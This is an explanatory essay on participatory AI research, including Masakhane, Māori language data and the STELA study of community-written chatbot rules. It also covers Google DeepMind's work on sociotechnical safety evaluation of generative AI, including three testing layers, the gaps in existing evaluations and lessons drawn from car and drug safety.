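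Birhane and colleagues were cautious about participation because of its history. In the 1920s, British administrators in Africa governed through local chiefs, which made colonial rule look as though Africans had a say in it. In the 1970s and 1980s, Scandinavian researchers used participation to give workers more control over their pay and tasks, while American companies adopted similar methods mainly to make better office products at lower cost.

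Birhane and colleagues therefore distinguished three aims of participation: improving a model's performance, improving the design process, and exploring with a community what it needs, including whether anyone should build the system at all. They found the third and most ambitious aim rare in AI, because it is slow and does not fit a field that values efficiency and record scores.

"Power to the People? Opportunities and Challenges for Participatory AI" compares three projects. One is the Data Cards Playbook, a Google toolkit of activities and templates that help people document datasets. It can make datasets better and more transparent, but participants have set tasks and little chance to discuss what the data will be used for. Better data could also improve a system that targets refugees.

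Masakhane, an online community, gave its members much more control. More than 400 people from over 20 countries worked on machine translation for African languages that researchers had neglected. Members moved freely between roles and voted on meeting agendas. They produced 46 benchmarks for translation from English into 39 African languages. But because they shared their work, companies with more data and computing power could profit from it without giving anything back.

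Māori speakers in New Zealand tried to prevent this. In 2018, they recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in 10 days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. They refused to release the data to companies and drew up rules requiring any technology made from it to directly benefit Māori people. This kept the data under their control but gave outside developers less to work with, whereas Masakhane helped other researchers at the risk of helping companies more.

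Birhane and colleagues warned against "participation-washing", in which organisers invite people to take part after already deciding what to do. They quoted Sherry Arnstein, who wrote in 1969 that participation without a transfer of power "allows the powerholders to claim that all sides were considered". They also argued that a company's consultation cannot replace a democratic decision, especially on matters such as law enforcement, where the state can use force.

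The paper lists 17 questions to help organisers avoid these problems, including whether participants can challenge the existence of a product, what they will own and whether they can withdraw without harm. An honest organiser would find these useful, but there is no minimum standard for the answers, so a company could go through the whole list and change nothing.

Birhane and colleagues also thought that many benefits of participation, such as a sense of empowerment, are gradual and hard to measure, and that the measures themselves may be inadequate. They may be right, but the difficulty of measuring these benefits makes it harder to tell whether a project helped people or its organizers only claim it did.

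### Asking communities for chatbot rules

Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *STELA*, used participation to write rules for chatbots. Isaac was the last of the six authors, who also included Mohamed and Gabriel. Developers had mostly taken such rules from experts, documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, or their own instincts. Bergman and colleagues wanted to know what rules historically marginalised groups in the United States would produce.

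The researchers recruited 44 people and paid them $150 each: 12 women, 9 Latino, 11 African American and 12 Southeast Asian participants. Experts on online abuse first listed harmful themes for each group. A language model then generated conversations between a user and a chatbot on these themes, and the researchers chose examples that were neither plainly harmless nor very toxic. Participants rated the chatbot's answers, discussed them in one of eight 90-minute video sessions, and rated them again.

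In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship. The chatbot said the user was no longer "underprivileged" after five years as a software engineer. A participant thought it should have said it could not judge this and suggested somewhere better to ask. Two of the authors turned comments like this into 38 rules, and outside experts checked the rules against what participants had said.

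Bergman and colleagues sorted these rules by theme and compared them with the published rules for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table gives the main differences. Percentages are shares of all the themes assigned in a ruleset, because some rules had more than one theme.

| Theme | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
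| Impartiality | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Helpfulness | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Humility | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Factual accuracy | 11% | 2% | 8% | 7% |

The participants wanted the chatbot to give sources and context and to avoid making assumptions about them. All four groups asked for factual accuracy. Some rules came from only one group, such as the Latino participants' rule against the term "illegal aliens". Claude's rules mentioned threats to human existence, which did not come up in the sessions.

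Bergman and colleagues suggested that people whose experiences others often dismiss may care more that a chatbot is careful and impartial, though they called this conjecture. The choice of conversations could explain part of the difference more simply, since people discussing ambiguous answers about scholarships and the wage gap are unlikely to propose rules about weapons. The researchers did not show the same conversations to other Americans, so the study cannot separate the effect of the participants' backgrounds from the effect of the conversations.

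Bergman and colleagues described the process as neither fully deliberative nor fully participatory. Participants did not have to agree with each other, talk to the chatbot themselves or propose rules. In Birhane and colleagues' terms, they helped improve a product but did not decide whether it should exist.

The study also left open whether the 38 rules would make a chatbot less harmful than the developers' rules. A second group of experts checked the rules against legal and human rights standards and found some conflicts. The authors left this feedback out of the published rules to keep to the participants' views, but thought developers might sometimes have to follow the experts instead.

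Other researchers have since involved communities in testing chatbots as well as in writing their rules. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) cites STELA as an example of research that communities help shape. The paper describes Samiksha, a test of healthcare chatbots for which community members helped provide the data and worked with experts on how to judge the answers.

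## Testing generative AI for harm

A chatbot with good rules may not follow them, and people may not be safer even if it does. Much of Isaac's published work since 2021 has been about how to test for both problems. Laura Weidinger, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, has usually been the lead author.

Weidinger, Isaac and a large group of colleagues began by describing 21 risks of language models, the programs behind chatbots, in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). A model might repeat stereotypes, work less well for some social groups or help a user who wants to cause harm. They traced many of the problems with stereotypes and toxic language to training data that contained harmful language and overrepresented some groups. Weidinger, Uesato and 21 colleagues, including Isaac, Gabriel and Birhane, sorted the risks into six areas in *Taxonomy of risks posed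 by language models* (2022).

Developers often test AI systems for harm with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items on which systems are scored and compared. In *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, including Isaac, warned that turning a predicted harm into a rigorous benchmark is not straightforward, and proposed six ways of characterising harmful text to help with this.

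### Three layers of testing

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposed a fuller method for testing AI that produces text, images, sound or video. All 13 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and Isaac was the last author. The main idea came from safety engineering. Engineers used to judge a system safe by checking each part for ways it could fail. This works less well when people and software interact freely, because accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. Weidinger and colleagues thought AI developers were making a similar mistake by testing models in isolation. Lum and Isaac had already avoided this mistake in Oakland by judging PredPol on what it did with the city's police records.

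The method has three layers, each of which takes in more of the system's surroundings:

| Layer | What testers examine | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The system's outputs, training data and other components | Human ratings, benchmarks, attempts to provoke bad behaviour |
| Human interaction | What happens to people who use the system | Psychological experiments, user research, monitoring of use |
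| Systemic impact | Effects on society, the economy and the environment | Pilot releases, impact assessments, forecasts and simulations |

Weidinger and colleagues followed one harm, misinformation, through all three layers. At the capability layer, testers measure how often a system's statements are false, for instance by comparing them with Wikipedia. The TruthfulQA benchmark measures how often a model gives false answers that it learned by imitating human writing. Other testers count how many answers an identified source supports, but this does not show whether the source is reliable. Answer keys also go out of date when knowledge changes, as it did with Covid-19.

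A system's error rate is also a poor guide to how many people it misleads. A video of a cat scuba diving is false, but few people would believe it. But in May 2023, an AI-generated picture led several news outlets to report an explosion at the Pentagon, and the American stock market briefly fell.

At the human interaction layer, researchers test whether people can recognise synthetic content, or whether exposure to it changes what they believe. Several studies that Weidinger and colleagues cited found that AI-generated misinformation deceived people more easily than human-written misinformation. Experiments can also show whether a remedy works. For example, labelling some content as fake may make people more likely to believe unlabelled content.

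An invented example shows why the second layer matters. Chatbot A answers 4% of questions falsely but displays its sources, and users believe a quarter of its false answers. Chatbot B answers only 2% falsely but sounds certain, and users believe three quarters of its false answers. A therefore misleads users on 1% of questions and B on 1.5%, so a tester who measured only accuracy would wrongly conclude that B is safer.

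At the systemic layer, researchers can follow public trust in the media over time or measure how much false synthetic content circulates. They can also compare places with different levels of access to an AI system. One study did this for ChatGPT by looking at activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. If activity falls more where people can use the chatbot, the chatbot is a likely cause.

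The same layers apply to more extreme risks. To assess whether a system could help someone make a biological weapon, testers can check whether it produces dangerous information, how hard it would be for a malicious user to use that information, and how the resulting weapon might spread. Weidinger and colleagues hoped that a shared method would help researchers who study present harms to work with those who worry about future systems.

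### What existing tests covered in 2023

Weidinger and colleagues also collected all the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. They found few or no tests for some harms, including harm to people's autonomy, the economy and the environment. Three quarters of the tests covered only text, four tests covered audio, and none covered video. Most examined the system alone, without considering its users or its effects on society.

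Even the harms with the most tests had patchy coverage. There were 83 tests for the misrepresentation of social groups, but 60 of them covered only text and 17% measured the association between gender and occupation. This narrow focus goes back to two benchmarks, Winogender and Winobias, which researchers built to study how language programs work out whom a pronoun refers to, such as whether "she" in a sentence means the doctor or the nurse. Other developers adopted them as general tests of bias, and the idea then spread to tests of image generators. A model could do well on such tests and still stereotype people by age, religion or disability.

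Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), again including Isaac, published a larger version of the survey in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*. They searched academic databases and developers' own documents for work published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023, and found more than 200 evaluations. The three gaps remained, and there were still only four tests for audio and none for video. The list of neglected harms changed slightly, adding malicious use and dropping leaks of private or dangerous information. The surveys' different search methods may partly explain this change.

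Rauh and colleagues searched only for publications in English. They did not check the quality of the tests they found, so the number of good tests was probably smaller than the total. The survey also does not cover tests built since 2023. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced AI, had worked with governments and AI developers when it published *The Evals Gap* (2024). It worried that policymakers and companies overestimated how many high-quality safety tests existed and underestimated how long they take to develop.

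### Lessons from cars and medicines

Isaac and Weidinger next worked with researchers outside Google on *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025). Weidinger shared the lead authorship with Deborah Raji, a doctoral candidate at the University of California, Berkeley, and Isaac was again the last author. Their other co-authors came from Microsoft, Anthropic, Hugging Face, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

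They argued that fixed benchmarks had helped researchers pursue shared goals but were a poor basis for decisions about products. A model that does well on test questions may do badly in a hospital or a classroom, and a benchmark can become obsolete within months. Yet companies used benchmark scores to decide on releases and advertise models, and governments used them to guide purchases. Generative AI is also harder to test than most software. People can use it for almost anything, the same question can produce different answers, and a relationship with a chatbot may develop over months.

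Other industries have faced some of these problems. Aircraft makers use simulations before anyone flies, and drug companies test drugs in stages before giving them to many patients, but some dangers appear only once a product is in use. After Covid-19 vaccination began, reports to an American database helped reveal cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Officials issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17.

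Weidinger and colleagues wanted similar monitoring of AI after release. But unlike a patient with chest pain, who knows that something is wrong, a person who believes a chatbot's false answer has no reason to report it.

The history of car safety shows how the focus of testing can change. Early efforts concentrated on drivers, with lessons, licences and laws against drunk driving. As accidents kept rising, attention moved to how well cars protect their occupants and, later in Europe, pedestrians and cyclists. Weidinger and colleagues expected AI tests to need similar revision. For example, monitoring might show that a model writes working code that users often misunderstand. Developers could then add a test of how easy the code is to read.

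Such revisions depend on people agreeing what they want to measure. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft, a co-author of the evaluation science paper, developed this point separately with Desai and colleagues in *Position* (2025). They recommended defining a concept precisely before building a test for it, as social scientists do with concepts such as democracy. For example, to measure text that demeans a social group, researchers might first decide to count comparisons with animals, objects and diseases. People who know nothing about machine learning could then object that the definition leaves out slurs. Defining concepts first addresses a problem that the three layers do not, because two teams can both test for "bias" at the same layer and measure different things.

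Car safety also needed institutions. The United States passed a national vehicle safety law in 1966, and the agency that enforces it has had millions of defective vehicles and tyres recalled. A 2015 report by the agency estimated that 613,501 lives were saved between 1960 and 2012. The law cannot explain the whole figure, because the period begins before it was passed.

For AI, Weidinger and colleagues called for more investment in shared testing tools, longer studies of users, and early tests based on how people actually use the systems. Since nobody can test every use, they suggested starting with risky uses, such as medicine and law, or those that affect the most vulnerable people. Testing is expensive. In 2022, Stanford researchers ran HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, on 30 models. A single run required $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 20,000 hours of computing on specialised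 chips, even though two companies provided their models for free. Older language tests could run on a laptop in a few hours. Experiments with people, which HELM did not include, would add to the cost.

The paper also appeared in the spring 2025 issue of *The Bridge*, the quarterly of America's National Academy of Engineering. Isaac, listed there as principal scientist and head of responsible research at Google DeepMind, edited the issue, "AI: Promises and Risks", with Marian Croak, a vice president at Google. The magazine goes to about 7,000 people, including members of Congress and government officials. In their introduction, Isaac and Croak wrote that it was urgent to address concerns about safety, misuse and misinformation, and asked how governments could guard against risks while promoting innovation. They left detailed proposals to the articles, one of which argued that governance is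 an essential part of innovation, not an obstacle to it.

### Releasing a system before its effects are known

The systemic layer is the hardest to put into practice, because a company has to decide whether to release a system before society has had time to react to it. Developers who test early have more chance to change a technology, but less information to go on. Weidinger and colleagues discussed this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in the 2023 paper.

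Waiting does not always give a clear answer either. People long suspected that social media contributed to eating disorders in teenagers before there was evidence for it. An effect too small to notice in one person can still matter across a population, and it may have several causes. If trust in news falls while millions of people use several chatbots and social networks, researchers may not be able to tell how much any one chatbot contributed.

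Weidinger and colleagues suggested forecasts and small pilots as partial solutions. Forecasters can compare what a model can do with the tasks in a job, but this does not show whether workers will become more productive or lose their jobs. Pilots provide more direct evidence. Researchers who observed one police force using an older kind of AI found that it amplified unfair discrimination. But a pilot's results may not apply elsewhere, and they can change when everyone adopts the technology. A firm whose staff write faster with a chatbot may gain customers at first, then lose the advantage when its competitors buy the same chatbot.

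In the paper, Weidinger and colleagues also divided responsibility for testing. They gave the company that builds a model the main duty to test its capabilities, but said independent auditors should test them too. The company that turns the model into a product is, in their view, best placed to study users, and a company that does both may be responsible for both kinds of testing. Governments and other outside groups are often best placed to study effects on society, because they have specialist knowledge, public data and reason to take a long view.

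This division of labour is sensible, but it gives public bodies the hardest measurements and little control over the release. They may also lack the necessary data, since the company that runs a product often has the only detailed records of how people use it. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged that companies may hold such data, but did not propose a rule requiring them to share it.

They said that evaluations must have real consequences. A company should be able to delay a release, or withdraw a system already in use, until it has dealt with a problem. They did not specify how much risk should trigger this. They thought the thresholds should come from a legitimate process, such as an expert group, a democratic institution or a fair discussion that includes the people affected. A laboratory that adopted the method would still need someone to set the thresholds before it could use the results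 to decide on a release.

*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind tested Gemini, its main family of models. Isaac was a senior author with Allan Dafoe. The report lists the 2023 paper among the research that informed the choice of what to test before Gemini's launch.

Gemini's developers tested the model regularly while they improved it. Before deciding whether to release it, the company ran separate tests with questions the developers had not seen, partly because developers can tune a model to a test they know. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which Isaac had studied in police statistics. Human testers also adapted their questions to Gemini's answers, and outside organisations examined the model.

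There is less evidence that the company used the upper two layers. Weidinger and colleagues wrote that they were adding methods that study people, but the report mainly covers tests of the model itself. To assess Gemini's behaviour, the teams relied mostly on fixed, automatically marked benchmarks, including a multiple-choice test of bias. A year later, Weidinger, Isaac and their co-authors called such benchmarks insufficient for judging how a system performs in the real world.
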